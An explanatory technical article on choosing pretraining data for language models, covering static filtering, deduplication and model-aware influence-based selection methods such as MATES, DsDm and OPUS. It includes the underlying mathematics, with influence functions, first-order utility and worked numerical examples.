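# Choosing pretraining data with a learned model of data influence

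## What does it mean to choose pretraining data for the model being trained?

Pretraining is the first stage of training a large language model, before developers adapt it to follow instructions or do a particular job. Pretraining data selection means choosing the texts the model learns from in that stage. Developers usually choose once, by collecting web pages, filtering them, and training on what remains. Since 2024, several research groups have tried choosing during training instead, by estimating which documents would help the model most at that point. Measuring this for every document would take too much computation, so some groups train a small second model to predict it. *MATES* (Yu, Das and Xiong, 2024), from Carnegie Mellon University, describes this design, and later methods extend it or compete with it.

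### Pretraining in brief

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, its parameters. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability for every token that could come next. Training means running the model over real text and changing the parameters so that the tokens that actually follow become more probable. The measure of error is the loss. For a text of $n$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and a model with parameters $\theta$, Wang, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *OPUS*, define it as

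$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i}),$$

where $p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i})$ is the probability that the model gives to the token in position $i$ after the tokens before it. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0. At a probability of one half the loss is about 0.69, and at one in a hundred about 4.6.

The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry for each parameter, and the entry is the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter rises. Moving the parameters a short way against the gradient therefore lowers the loss a little. The rule that turns a gradient into a change of parameters is the optimiser, and one application of it is an optimiser step, or training step. In the simplest version, stochastic gradient descent, the step is

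$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t\, g_t,$$

with $g_t$ the gradient at step $t$ and $\eta_t$ a small number, the learning rate. Developers of language models mostly use more elaborate optimisers such as AdamW, which keeps running averages of past gradients and rescales each parameter's change accordingly. The parameters then move in a somewhat different direction from the one the raw gradient gives, which complicates any method that judges documents by their gradients.

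Each step uses a batch of texts, and the optimiser updates the parameters using the average of their gradients, so the choice of documents in the batch influences which way the parameters move. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) compared web corpora using batches of about 2 million tokens, so a run over 28 billion tokens took about 14,000 steps. Developers save copies of the parameters, called checkpoints, during training.

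### More text than anyone can train on

Common Crawl, a public archive of website snapshots running since 2007, had produced 100 snapshots by mid-2024, totaling petabytes of data. Penedo and colleagues, at the AI company Hugging Face, processed 96 of them. Basic filtering left about 36 trillion tokens, and their finished dataset, FineWeb, holds 15 trillion. The MATES experiments trained each model on 25 billion tokens from C4, an older cleaned web corpus of about 172 billion tokens. Yu and colleagues argue that computing power is often the tightest limit on pretraining, since the web offers far more text than a model can be trained on with the computing power available.

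The largest developers may instead run short of text. Wang and colleagues cite a 2022 projection that readily available, high-quality public text could run out between 2026 and 2028. A developer in that position faces much the same problem, because it has to decide which of the remaining tokens are worth a training step.

Quality also varies widely. Web pages contain navigation menus, repeated boilerplate and gibberish, and training on such text can make a model worse, possibly because few people use a model for anything like it. But Penedo and colleagues point out that a filter that removes too much leaves a dataset too small for a general-purpose model.

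### Filtering the corpus before training starts

Static selection means scoring and filtering the corpus once, before training starts. Most large pretraining projects do some of it, usually by applying several filters one after another. The filters use different criteria for "good" text.

Rule filters select documents by their surface features. To find useful rules, Penedo and colleagues computed more than fifty statistics on a better and a worse version of the same 2013 snapshot and looked for values that were much more common in the worse one. They tested the sixteen resulting candidate rules by training models on the filtered text, and kept three. These remove a document if 12% or fewer of its lines end in punctuation, if at least 10% of its characters are in duplicated lines, or if at least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters. Together the rules removed about 22% of the tokens.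 They assume that bad text has a recognisable shape, which is true of menus and lists of keywords, but a poem can have the same shape.

Deduplication removes repeated text. The common technique, MinHash, finds documents whose short word sequences largely overlap; Penedo and colleagues set it to catch documents at least 75% alike. MinHash misses pages that have the same content in different words. To find these, *SemDeDup* (Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues, 2023) used embeddings, lists of numbers that a neural network assigns to texts so that texts of similar meaning get similar numbers. It sorted the embeddings of C4 documents into 11,000 clusters, looked for very similar pairs within each cluster, and kept one document from each group of near-copies. A model trained for several passes over the reduced corpus matched one trained once on the full data, with 10–15% less computation.

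A second copy of a document teaches a model little, but deduplication doesn't test whether the first was worth keeping. Abbas and colleagues say their method does not address bad or misleading data. When Penedo and colleagues deduplicated all their snapshots against one another, the tenth of an old snapshot that they kept was worse than the nine tenths they removed. It had more advertisements and incoherent keyword lists. Deduplicating each snapshot separately gave better models, so they did that instead. Current pipelines combine word matching with clustering by meaning. *CuraWeb* (2026) describes matching word sequences first and then clustering, using a weighted vote instead of a hard similarity cut-off to lose fewer technical documents that merely look alike.

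A more direct approach is to select text that resembles a corpus already known to be good. Xie, Santurkar and colleagues (2023) describe one such method, DSIR, in *Data Selection for Language Models via Importance Resampling*. DSIR counts the words and adjacent word pairs in each document, sorted into 10,000 bins, and estimates how probable those counts are in the target corpus and in the raw one. It weights each document by the ratio of the first probability to the second, then draws documents at random in proportion to their weights. For a general-purpose model, the target was Wikipedia and books. The method is fast, and picked 100 million documents from a large corpus in four and a half hours on one machine without graphics processors. However, it judges text only by how closely its vocabulary matches the target's, so the results depend heavily on the choice of target. When Xie and colleagues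 used DSIR to prepare a model for eight classification tasks and deliberately chose the worst-suited target for each, scores fell by 6% on average.

The newest static filters use a larger language model to judge text. For *QuRating*, Wettig, Gupta and colleagues (2024) used GPT-3.5 to compare pairs of texts on four questions: which has the better writing style, which contains more facts and trivia, which has more educational value, and which takes more expertise to understand. They collected 250,000 comparisons for each question and trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model to give every text a rating $s$ such that the probability of text B beating text A is $\sigma(s_B - s_A)$, where $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. They then used this model to rate 260 billion tokens without running GPT-3.5 on each document. Penedo and colleagues filtered FineWeb in a similar way. They used Llama-3-70B,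 a large open model, to grade 460,000 pages for educational value from 0 to 5, and trained a small classifier to imitate the grades. Only pages with a grade of 3 or more went into FineWeb-Edu, which reduced 15 trillion tokens to 1.3 trillion.

Using such filters assumes that the qualities a reader would admire are the ones that help a model learn. Often they do help. A model trained on FineWeb-Edu answered 57% of the school science questions in ARC, against 46% for one trained on FineWeb. But Wettig and colleagues found that selecting for writing style hardly improved performance on tasks, even though it gave the lowest prediction error on ordinary text, and that taking only the top-rated documents gave models that were strong on some tasks and weak on others. The FineWeb-Edu classifier also favours pages on teaching and history over pages on business, entertainment or travel, a preference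 that its single score doesn't show. *Edu-QuRating* (2026) replaces the one educational score with several, on the grounds that a single score is hard to inspect or to adapt to a particular purpose.

### Value for a particular model and a particular goal

All these filters score a document without reference to the model that will be trained on it. In *DsDm*, Engstrom, Feldmann and Mądry (2024) at MIT found that selecting text by its resemblance to good sources often did no better than selecting at random, and sometimes did worse. Their method, also called DsDm, estimates how each document changes a trained model's loss on chosen tasks. For SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test built on Wikipedia passages, the resemblance methods chose encyclopedic prose about history and religion, while DsDm's choices included garbled advice on buying leather sofas in Toronto. For two other tasks, DsDm's selections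 often looked like nonsense, but the models trained on its selections did best on all three tasks.

On this view, a document's value depends on what one wants the model to do well and on what the model has already learned. Text that helps with reading comprehension may do nothing for algorithms. Text that the model can already predict almost perfectly produces very little loss, and usually very little change in the parameters. Yu and colleagues describe an article about an American football game that was one of the two most helpful of 80,000 sampled documents after 20,000 training steps, but ranked only around 23,000th after 30,000 steps. They chose it as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common such swings are.

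Model-aware selection applies this idea by scoring data by its effect on the model being trained. It can happen before or during training. *DataFlex* (Liang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes offline selection, where the subset is fixed before training, from online selection, which follows the current state of the model. DsDm is offline because it estimates effects beforehand and then keeps the selection fixed, while MATES updates its scores during training and is therefore online.

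### Reference data and reference loss

Judging whether a document "helps" requires a measure that is quick to compute and available throughout training. The methods in this field use reference data, a small fixed set of text kept out of training. The model's average prediction error on this text, called the reference loss, stands in for the performance one wants. Some papers call reference data target, validation or proxy data.

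MATES uses LAMBADA, following DsDm, which included it among its target tasks. In *The LAMBADA dataset*, Paperno, Kruszewski and colleagues (2016) collected narrative passages whose last word people can guess after reading the whole passage but not from the last sentence alone. For example, a passage about a woman searching for her lost dog might end with "Behind the shed, at last, she found the …". Someone who saw only that sentence could fill the blank with almost anything. To do well, a model has to use information from across the whole passage. None of the language models that Paperno and colleagues tried got more than 1% of the words right.

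Suppose that a model gives "dog" a probability of 0.20. Its loss on the passage is $-\log 0.20$, or about 1.61. If the probability rises to 0.25 after some further training, the loss drops to about 1.39. Averaging over all the passages gives the reference loss, and the fall in reference loss caused by training on a document is that document's influence. A positive influence means that the document helped. (The numbers are invented, and a single document would normally move them far less.)

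The reference passages must stay out of the training text, because the model could otherwise lower its loss on them by memorising the answers. Wang and colleagues build this condition into their definitions. The reference data are also separate from the final tests. Yu and colleagues used LAMBADA to steer training, then tested their models on nine other tasks, from science questions to everyday reasoning. A low reference loss is useful only so far as it carries over to tasks like these. LAMBADA is unusual in being the only one of four tasks on which the resemblance methods did about as well as DsDm. Engstrom and colleagues suggest this may be because it is the only one that comes without instructions.

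### The methods, 2024 to 2026

DsDm (January 2024) treats selection as finding the training set that produces the lowest loss on the target tasks. It approximates the answer by assuming each document has a fixed effect on that loss, regardless of what else is in the set.

MATES followed in June 2024 and repeats the choice during training. After a first stage on random text, it measures how a sample of documents influences the current model and trains a small network, the data influence model, to predict the influence of the rest. It then draws a fifth of the corpus for the next 10,000 steps, favouring documents with high predicted influence, and repeats the process from the measurement step.

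*Data-Efficient Pretraining with Group-Level Data Influence Modeling* (Yu, Peng and colleagues, Carnegie Mellon and Meta, February 2025) presented Group-MATES. It predicts the combined influence of documents trained on together, because two similar documents can be worth less as a pair than their separate scores suggest.

MATES starts its data influence model from BERT, an existing pretrained network. *BLISS* (Hao, Yu and colleagues, October 2025; ICML 2026) argues that using outside models of this kind makes it hard to tell how much of any gain comes from the selection itself. It trains two small models from scratch, one to score documents and a proxy model to stand in for the large model. It also tracks the effect of a choice over several training steps instead of one.

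OPUS (February 2026), partly the work of Alibaba's Qwen team, computes scores directly from gradients at every training step instead of using a learned predictor. It corrects the scores for the way the optimiser reshapes each update.

*DAiSy* (Fan and Jaggi, 25 November 2026), from the Swiss university EPFL, is the latest of these methods. It returns to a learned predictor but reduces it to a linear formula applied to stored embeddings. It refits the formula every few steps to scores that ordinary training produces with almost no extra computation, so the large model never has to process a document it will not train on.

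## Why can the best next batch not be found by search?

The online methods all approximate the same ideal procedure, which is to try every possible batch on a copy of the model before each training step, measure the reference loss each time, and train the real model on the batch that gave the lowest loss. No computer could finish this search for even one step on a realistic corpus, so the methods differ mainly in which parts of the procedure they leave out.

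### The objective

In slightly simplified notation, Yu and colleagues write the goal of MATES as

$$B^* = \arg\min_{B}\ L_r\big(A(\theta, B)\big).$$

Here $\theta$ is the current model's parameters and $B$ is a possible batch of documents from the training corpus. $A$ is the optimiser, so $A(\theta, B)$ gives the parameters after one training step on that batch. $L_r$ is the average loss on the reference data, so $L_r(A(\theta, B))$ is the reference loss after the step. The symbol $\arg\min_B$ means the batch that gives the lowest such loss, and $B^*$ is that batch. Training on $B^*$ changes the parameters slightly, so the best batch has to be found again for the next step.

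With four documents and batches of two, there are six possible batches. Searching for the best one would mean copying the model, training the copy for one step on the first pair, measuring its reference loss, discarding it, and repeating this for the other five pairs.

This objective covers only the next training step. Developers want a good model at the end of training, and the batch that helps most now may not be the one that leads to it. Engstrom and colleagues define DsDm's objective by the model at the end of training, but testing a single option then takes a whole run instead of one step. The one-step objective is therefore already a compromise to save compute, although it does make the choice depend on what the current model has learned.

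### Counting the batches

The number of ways to choose $k$ documents from $n$ is

$$\binom{n}{k} = \frac{n!}{k!\,(n-k)!}.$$

A batch in MATES has 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens each. Even with only 100,000 candidates, there are about $10^{1393}$ possible batches, and each would need a training step and an evaluation on the reference data. The full pool can be far larger, since Engstrom and colleagues count about 217 million sequences of this length in C4. Trying every batch is impractical even with a much smaller pool. In its experiments with GPT-2 models, OPUS, the method of Wang and colleagues, considers 32 sequences at a time, and there are about 601 million ways to choose half of them.

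The best batch is hard to find because the loss after a step depends on all 512 documents together, so testing smaller groups isn't guaranteed to reveal it. The huge number of options doesn't by itself make the problem hard. A list of 100,000 documents has far more than $10^{1393}$ possible orders, yet a computer can sort it in a fraction of a second, because comparing two items at a time gives enough information to find the right order. The search also can't follow a slope, as training does, because a document is either in the batch or out of it and can't be changed by a tiny amount like a parameter. *RL-Guided Data Selection for Language Model Finetuning* (2025) calls the exact problem intractable in fine-tuning, the further training of a pretrained model for a narrower purpose, because the objective has no derivative with respect to the subset and evaluating any subset requires training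 on it.

One common compromise is greedy search, which builds the batch one document at a time. It tries every candidate alone and keeps the best, then tries every remaining candidate alongside that one, and so on. Choosing 512 documents from 100,000 this way takes about 51 million trials. If adding a document never hurts and its benefit only shrinks as the batch grows, greedy search is guaranteed to achieve at least 63% of the best possible improvement. Reference loss need not meet these conditions, since some documents raise it. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) rejected plain greedy search for *GREATS*, an earlier method for choosing documents at every step, because each trial requires updating the model and measuring the loss again.

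Could knowing how pairs of documents interact be enough? Zhang, Wang and Li (2026), in *Pick the Mixture, Not the Samples*, study this case for fine-tuning data. They approximate the value of a set $S$ as

$$u(S) \approx \sum_{j \in S} v_j + \sum_{\{i,j\} \subseteq S} \varphi_{ij},$$

where $v_j$ is the value of document $j$ alone and $\varphi_{ij}$ is what the pair $i,j$ gains or loses by being together. For 100,000 candidates there are about 5 billion pairs to measure. Even with every one of those numbers known, Zhang and colleagues prove that the search is APX-hard. This means that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a result arbitrarily close to the best unless P = NP, that is, unless every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve.

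The proof connects the search for the best batch to MAX-CUT, the old problem of dividing the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. Suppose each document is a point whose value is its number of links, and the total value of the chosen documents falls by 2 for every link between two of them. The total then equals the number of links between chosen and unchosen documents, so anyone who could always find the best set could also solve MAX-CUT. The theorem rules out a general shortcut that would work for any pattern of interactions, but it concerns the worst case, and a real corpus may be easier.

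Unlimited computing power would remove these obstacles, but the reference data would still limit what a search could find. In *Towards Faithful Data Selection*, Inane, Haghifam and colleagues (2026) study choosing a whole training subset for classification. They construct problems in which a small subset gives an accurate model, but no selection method can reliably identify it unless the validation set is far larger than the training set. MATES, by contrast, used 1,024 reference examples to choose among millions of sequences. The result is not very worrying, because it depends on data built so that the selector cannot tell which rare cases will matter later. For a selector that keeps a fifth of the data, the theorem guarantees only that the error rate is at least about 1.3 in 100,000. But it does show that the subset that scores best on a small reference set can differ from the one that is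 best for new text.

### Adding up separate effects

MATES makes the search manageable by assuming that each document has its own effect on the reference loss, whatever else is in the batch. The effect of a batch is then the sum of the effects of its documents:

$$L_r(\theta) - L_r\big(A(\theta, B)\big) \approx \sum_{i \in B} I_i.$$

The left side is the fall in reference loss after training on the batch, and $I_i$ is the influence of document $i$ on the current model. Equation 4 in the MATES paper has just the loss after the step on the left side, but it makes sense only if the left side is the change in loss. Otherwise, a batch of documents with no effect, whose influences sum to 0, would give a reference loss of 0, which would mean perfect prediction.

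Under this assumption, the best batch is the 512 documents with the highest influence. Finding them requires scoring each candidate once and sorting the scores, which takes 100,000 trials instead of $10^{1393}$.

The assumption is reasonable for a small enough step. Suppose that the optimiser is stochastic gradient descent, with $g_i$ the gradient of document $i$, $g_r$ the gradient of the reference loss and $\eta$ the learning rate. For a batch of $k$ documents, the parameters move by $-\frac{\eta}{k}\sum_i g_i$. Over a short distance the reference loss changes almost in a straight line, so its fall is approximately

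$$\frac{\eta}{k}\sum_{i \in B} g_i \cdot g_r,$$

where the dot is an inner product: multiply the matching entries of the two lists and add the results. Each document contributes one term, and no term depends on any other document. The factor $1/k$ appears because the optimiser averages gradients, which means that the batch effect is strictly an average of one-document effects and not a sum. Since every batch has the same size, this makes no difference to which one is best.

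AdamW complicates the argument because its step isn't simply proportional to the gradient. In OPUS, Wang and colleagues handle this by holding the optimiser's running averages fixed while they compare batches and ignoring the new batch's effect on the average of squared gradients. The step then has one part that is the same for every batch and another that is proportional to the batch gradient, with each entry rescaled. The shared part doesn't affect the ranking, so the sum still holds as an approximation.

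Yu and colleagues also tested whether documents' separate scores still apply when the documents are trained on together. They ran trial steps on 80,000 batches of 16 documents and used a linear regression to divide each batch's effect among its documents. The resulting ranking largely agreed with the ranking from single-document trials on the same model. This is somewhat reassuring, but the regression assumes that the documents' effects add up, so it is poorly suited to detecting interactions between them. A real batch is also 32 times larger.

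A small example from Zhang and colleagues shows how the assumption that separate values add up can fail. Three items are worth 1, 1 and 0.99 separately, but the first two are worth only 1 together, as two near-copies might be. Sorting by separate value picks those two, although replacing either with the third would give a total of 1.99. In their later work on Group-MATES, Yu and colleagues found that choosing by separate effects and choosing by joint effects begin to select different documents after only about a hundred documents, which is less than a single batch.

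The usual approach is still to score documents and sort them. DsDm estimates each document's effect on the final loss and takes the documents with the lowest values. *Joint Selection for Large-Scale Pre-Training Data via Policy Gradient-based Mask Learning* (2025) describes per-document metrics as the common substitute for searching the corpus directly, which would take too much compute. *OptiSelect* (2026), one of the newest online methods, draws more candidates than it needs at each step, ranks them one by one and keeps the highest-ranked.

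### The cost of scoring every document

Additivity removes the combinatorial problem, but each document still needs a score. The most direct way to get one is a local probe, which trains a copy of the current model on one document for one step and measures the reference loss again. For the 1-billion-parameter model in MATES, a probe takes about 2.5 seconds on one GPU, so probing 100,000 candidates would take about 2.9 GPU-days. The whole training run took four days on eight GPUs, or 32 GPU-days. Probing that many candidates at every step would use as much GPU time as the entire run after about 11 of its 50,000 steps.

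So MATES doesn't score afresh for every batch, but only once for each stage of 10,000 steps. At 512 sequences per step, a stage needs 5.12 million sequences, and with a selection ratio of 20% these come from a candidate pool of 25.6 million. Probing the pool would take

$$25{,}600{,}000 \times 2.5\ \text{seconds} = 64{,}000{,}000\ \text{seconds},$$

or about 740 GPU-days for one stage. That is 23 times the cost of the whole training run, and a run has four such stages after its random first one. On the same eight GPUs, choosing the data for a stage would take three months and training on it would take less than a day.

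Probing the full pool takes about 7.5 times as many FLOPs as pretraining the model. Yu and colleagues report $0.83 \times 10^{19}$ FLOPs for 160,000 probes, which implies about $133 \times 10^{19}$ for the full pool, against $17.67 \times 10^{19}$ for pretraining. This ratio is lower than the earlier 23, presumably because one-document training steps leave much of a GPU idle, but it is still far too high for a technique meant to save computation.

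Replacing trial steps with gradients still takes too much computation if it requires a gradient for every document in the corpus. Yu and colleagues tried this with LESS, a method for choosing fine-tuning data that compares each document's gradient with the gradient of the reference data. For their 410-million-parameter model, selection raised the total from $6.35 \times 10^{19}$ to $246.35 \times 10^{19}$ FLOPs, so they left LESS out of the experiments with the larger model. OPUS keeps gradient scoring practical by scoring only a small buffer of documents at a time and taking some shortcuts in the arithmetic, but most of the corpus is then not considered for any given batch.

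### Measuring a sample and predicting the rest

MATES keeps the large pool but does not measure every document in it. At the end of the first stage, it probes 80,000 documents drawn from the same kind of text as the training corpus. That is one probe for every 320 candidates in the pool, and it takes about 2.3 GPU-days instead of the 740 needed to probe them all. The data influence model learns from these measurements and then scores the whole pool. At later stages, the influence model starts from its previous version and needs only 20,000 new probes. This works only if documents with recognisably similar text tend to have similar effects on the model being pretrained, which has to be tested because the mathematics does not guarantee it.

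Between the ideal batch $B^*$ and the documents that MATES actually trains on there are now four approximations:

- Effects are additive. A document gets the same score whether or not the batch already contains something very like it.
- The view is one step long. A probe records the immediate change in reference loss and misses any benefit that appears only after further training.
- Most scores are predictions. The data influence model has seen measurements for only a small fraction of documents, and it can be wrong about the rest.
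- Scores age. By the last batch of a stage, the model has taken almost 10,000 steps since the probes, and a document that was useful at the start may no longer be.

These errors need different remedies. Yu and colleagues check their data influence model by comparing its predictions with measured influences that it didn't train on, which tests only the third item on the list. Even if those predictions were perfect, they would still describe the effect of one document, over one step, on an old copy of the main model. More probes or a larger data influence model would improve the predictions but wouldn't make the other three assumptions more accurate. OPUS avoids prediction errors and outdated scores because it has no learned predictor and doesn't reuse scores over a whole stage, but it still judges each batch by the loss one step later.

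## How is one document's effect on the reference loss measured?

The local probe is a one-step trial on a copy of the model. Yu and colleagues justify it with the influence function, which statisticians use to estimate how a fitted model would change if one data point counted for slightly more. First-order utility and DsDm have roots in the same theory. But the theory describes a model that has finished learning, so the justification needs some checking for a model still in pretraining.

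### The classical influence function

Statisticians developed influence functions in the 1970s and 1980s, mostly for linear models of small datasets. Koh and Liang (2017) adapted them to modern machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*. They estimated how a model's error on a test example would change if a training example had more weight or were missing. Retraining the model for every example would take far too long, so they used only the trained model to make the estimate. The derivation below replaces their test example with the reference data.

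Suppose that training has found the parameters $\theta^*$ with the lowest average loss on $n$ documents,

$$R(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_i(\theta),$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss on document $i$. Now give one document $x$ a small extra weight $\epsilon$. The best parameters shift to

$$\theta_\epsilon = \arg\min_\theta\ \big[R(\theta) + \epsilon\,\ell_x(\theta)\big].$$

At a minimum the gradient is zero, since otherwise a small move would lower the loss further. This is the optimality condition:

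$$\nabla R(\theta_\epsilon) + \epsilon\,\nabla \ell_x(\theta_\epsilon) = 0.$$

The condition holds for every small $\epsilon$, so the left side does not change as $\epsilon$ changes, and its derivative with respect to $\epsilon$ is zero too. At $\epsilon = 0$ this gives

$$H\,\frac{d\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon} + g_x = 0,$$

with $g_x$ the gradient of the document's loss and $H$ the Hessian of the average training loss. The Hessian is a square table with a row and a column for every parameter. Each entry is the rate at which the slope along one parameter changes as another parameter moves, so the whole table describes how the loss curves around the current point. Solving for the shift gives

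$$\frac{d\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1}g_x.$$

The reference loss changes by the reference gradient $g_r$ times the shift in the parameters, so

$$\frac{dL_r}{d\epsilon} = -\,g_r \cdot H^{-1} g_x.$$

This is the classical influence function. A negative value means that extra weight on the document lowers the reference loss. The sign convention elsewhere in this field is the opposite.

The inverse Hessian accounts for the rest of the corpus. Koh and Liang describe it as the "resistance" of the other training points. Where the loss curves steeply, moving the parameters would raise the loss on many other documents, so one document can't shift them far. When Koh and Liang left this term out for a classifier that tells handwritten 1s from 7s, every training image of a 7 appeared to help the model recognise a particular 7, although many of those images hindered it.

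A model with a single parameter $w$ illustrates the formula. Suppose the corpus has two documents, P with loss $(w-4)^2/2$ and N with loss $(w+1)^2/2$, and let the reference loss be $(w-3)^2/2$. Training minimises the average loss on P and N, which gives $w = 1.5$. At that point the Hessian is 1, the reference gradient is −1.5 and the gradient of P is −2.5, so P has a classical influence of −3.75. Adding a weight of 0.1 to P should therefore lower the reference loss by about 0.375. Retraining with that weight moves $w$ to about 1.73 and lowers the reference loss by 0.315. The estimate is somewhat high because it is a linear approximation and the loss is curved.

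The Hessian of a model with a billion parameters has $10^{18}$ entries. Koh and Liang compute $H^{-1}g_r$ once, by repeated multiplications that never need the whole Hessian, and then take its inner product with each document's gradient. On a simple classifier of handwritten digits, the predicted changes closely matched the changes they saw when they removed an example and retrained. That classifier met both conditions of the derivation, because training had reached the minimum and the loss was convex (shaped like a single bowl).

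### From the formula to a local probe

Yu and colleagues start from the same formula. Each document in a corpus of $n$ has weight $1/n$ in the average, so adding $x$ to the corpus amounts to setting $\epsilon = 1/n$. The parameters then move by about $-\frac{1}{n}H^{-1}g_x$, and substituting this movement into the formula gives

$$\frac{dL_r}{d\epsilon} \approx n\, g_r\cdot(\theta_{1/n} - \theta^*) \approx n\,\big[L_r(\theta_{1/n}) - L_r(\theta^*)\big].$$

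Apart from the constant $n$, influence is now a difference between two reference losses, one with the extra document and one without it. The Hessian has disappeared from the expression, although it still determines where $\theta_{1/n}$ lies. Yu and colleagues then replace the fully trained model $\theta^*$ with the current model $\theta$, and the retrained model with the result of one training step on $x$. They reverse the sign so that positive means helpful, and arrive at the measured influence:

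$$I_x = L_r(\theta) - L_r\big(A(\theta, x)\big).$$

The replacement is the weak point because the derivation relied on a gradient of zero, and a model in the middle of pretraining is still improving because its gradient is far from zero. Its Hessian may also have directions in which the loss curves downwards. In those directions, the formula could move the parameters towards a maximum instead of a minimum.

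The MATES paper deals with this by damping, as Koh and Liang did. Damping adds the same number $\lambda$ to every diagonal entry of the Hessian, with $\lambda$ large enough to make the loss curve upwards in all directions. This makes the Hessian invertible, but it doesn't make the gradient zero. Koh and Liang explain that, near a minimum, the damped formula correlates with the result of a single Newton step (a jump to the lowest point of the bowl that best fits the loss nearby) and no longer predicts where training would end.

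Their evidence that damping works comes from a small image classifier with 2,616 parameters. Over its 100 most influential training images, the predicted and actual changes in loss had a correlation of 0.86. The classifier had nearly converged after 500,000 training steps, since another 500,000 lowered its training loss only from 0.14 to 0.12. The models in MATES have hundreds of millions of parameters and are first probed after 10,000 of 50,000 steps, when they are far from converged. The classifier result gives little reason to expect the formula to hold for them.

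The link between the formula and the probe is also looser than the derivation suggests. If $\lambda$ is much larger than the curvature, $(H + \lambda I)^{-1}$ is nearly $1/\lambda$ times the identity, and the formula reduces to

$$-\frac{1}{\lambda}\,g_r\cdot g_x.$$

When damping outweighs the curvature, which is the part of the theory that represents the other documents, the damped influence function agrees with a gradient-descent probe. Both then give, to a first approximation, the change in reference loss from one step of stochastic gradient descent on the document.

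The probe is still a valid measurement, and its validity doesn't depend on influence function theory. MATES aims to find the batch that most lowers the reference loss after the next step, and a probe measures exactly that effect for a batch of one document. But the theory doesn't justify extending the result to the finished model, so "oracle", the papers' name for measured influence, is a little strong.

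### The one-parameter model during training

The same two documents show what a probe measures. Training starts at $w = 0$, where the reference loss is 4.5, and the learning rate is 0.1. The gradient of P is −4, so a step on P moves $w$ to 0.4 and lowers the reference loss to 3.38, an influence of 1.12. A step on N moves $w$ to −0.1 and raises the reference loss to 4.805, an influence of −0.305.

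| Start | Document | $w$ after one step | Reference loss, before and after | Measured influence | First-order estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $w=0$ | P | 0.4 | 4.5, 3.38 | 1.12 | 1.2 |
| $w=0$ | N | −0.1 | 4.5, 4.805 | −0.305 | −0.3 |
| $w=3.5$ | P | 3.55 | 0.125, 0.151 | −0.026 | −0.025 |
| $w=3.5$ | N | 3.05 | 0.125, 0.001 | 0.124 | 0.225 |

If training has moved $w$ past 3, to 3.5, P now moves the model further from the reference optimum and N moves it back. The same probe therefore gives the opposite result for each document, although only the model has changed.

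### First-order utility

The last column of the table comes from a cheaper calculation. For a small step of gradient descent, the fall in reference loss is

$$I_x = \eta\, g_r\cdot g_x - \frac{\eta^2}{2}\, g_x\cdot H_r\, g_x + \dots,$$

where $H_r$ is the Hessian of the reference loss. First-order utility keeps only the first term. At $w=0$ the reference gradient is −3, so the estimate for P is $0.1 \times (-3) \times (-4) = 1.2$. It is too high by 0.08, which is the second term. For N the second term is only 0.005, because the gradient of N is a quarter of the size and the term grows with its square.

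The estimate takes less computation than probing because it needs the reference gradient only once for all documents, whereas each probe has to run the updated copy over the reference data again. MATES uses 1,024 reference examples, so these repeated runs are a large part of the work. TracIn, a method from 2020, scores training examples by gradient inner products of this kind, and DAiSy obtains similar scores from the ordinary training pass. For their comparison with LESS, Yu and colleagues used cosine similarity, which divides out the lengths of both gradients, so the score shows whether a document moves the model in a useful direction but not how strongly. In a model with a single parameter, for example, every helpful document would score 1 and every harmful one −1.

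With plain gradient descent and the same learning rate, the second term also penalizes documents with large gradients more heavily in a probe than in real training. One sequence in a real batch of 512 contributes 1/512 of the average gradient, but in a probe it supplies the whole gradient, so the probe takes a much larger step for that document. In the last row of the table, for example, N scores 0.124 instead of 0.225 because its large step uses up most of the available improvement. As one document among hundreds, N would contribute almost in proportion to its first-order utility.

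The optimiser can change the answer more drastically. Adam, the basis of AdamW, divides each parameter's update by the typical size of that parameter's recent gradients. If its running averages stay fixed, a document's utility is proportional to

$$\sum_j \frac{g_{r,j}\; g_{x,j}}{\sqrt{v_j}},$$

where $j$ runs over the parameters and $\sqrt{v_j}$ is the typical gradient size for parameter $j$. Take a model with two parameters, a reference gradient of (1, 1) and a document gradient of (3, −1). The plain inner product is 2, so the document looks helpful. But suppose recent gradients have typically been about 10 for the first parameter and 0.5 for the second. The scaled sum is then $3/10 - 1/0.5 = -1.7$, and training on the document would do harm.

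This is why OPUS corrects its gradient scores for the optimiser. A local probe doesn't need this correction because it runs the optimiser itself, but its copy of the model has to start with the optimiser's running averages from the main run. If Adam starts afresh, its first step moves every parameter by about the same distance, however large or small the gradient, so the update differs from the one the main model would receive.

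### DsDm and its fixed proxy

DsDm estimates effects on the loss at the end of training with datamodels, which are formulas that predict a trained model's loss from the list of documents in its training set. Engstrom and colleagues use a linear version, in which every document adds a fixed amount to the loss or takes a fixed amount away:

$$\text{predicted loss}(S) = \sum_{i\in S}\tau_i.$$

The direct way to find the amounts $\tau_i$ is to train many models on random subsets of the corpus, record each model's loss, and fit the formula by regression. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) describes this as an oracle of sorts, since it predicts well but takes too much compute. Each data point in the regression requires a complete training run, and an accurate fit may take tens or even hundreds of thousands of runs.

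TRAK, their replacement, needs only a few trained models. It works in four steps:

1. Train a model and approximate its output near the final parameters by a straight line, $f(z;\theta) \approx f(z;\theta^*) + \nabla f(z;\theta^*)\cdot(\theta-\theta^*)$, where $z$ is an example and $f$ measures the model's confidence in the right answer.
2. Treat training as if it were logistic regression, a simple convex classifier, with these gradients as its inputs. Statisticians have had a good formula for the effect of leaving out one example from such a classifier since 1981. It comes from a single Newton step.
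3. Shrink each gradient by multiplying it by a random matrix, which roughly preserves the inner products.
4. Repeat the calculation on several models and average, because two runs on the same data end with different parameters.

For one model, the resulting score of training document $i$ for a target example $z$ is

$$\phi(z)^\top\,(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\,\phi_i\,(1-p_i),$$

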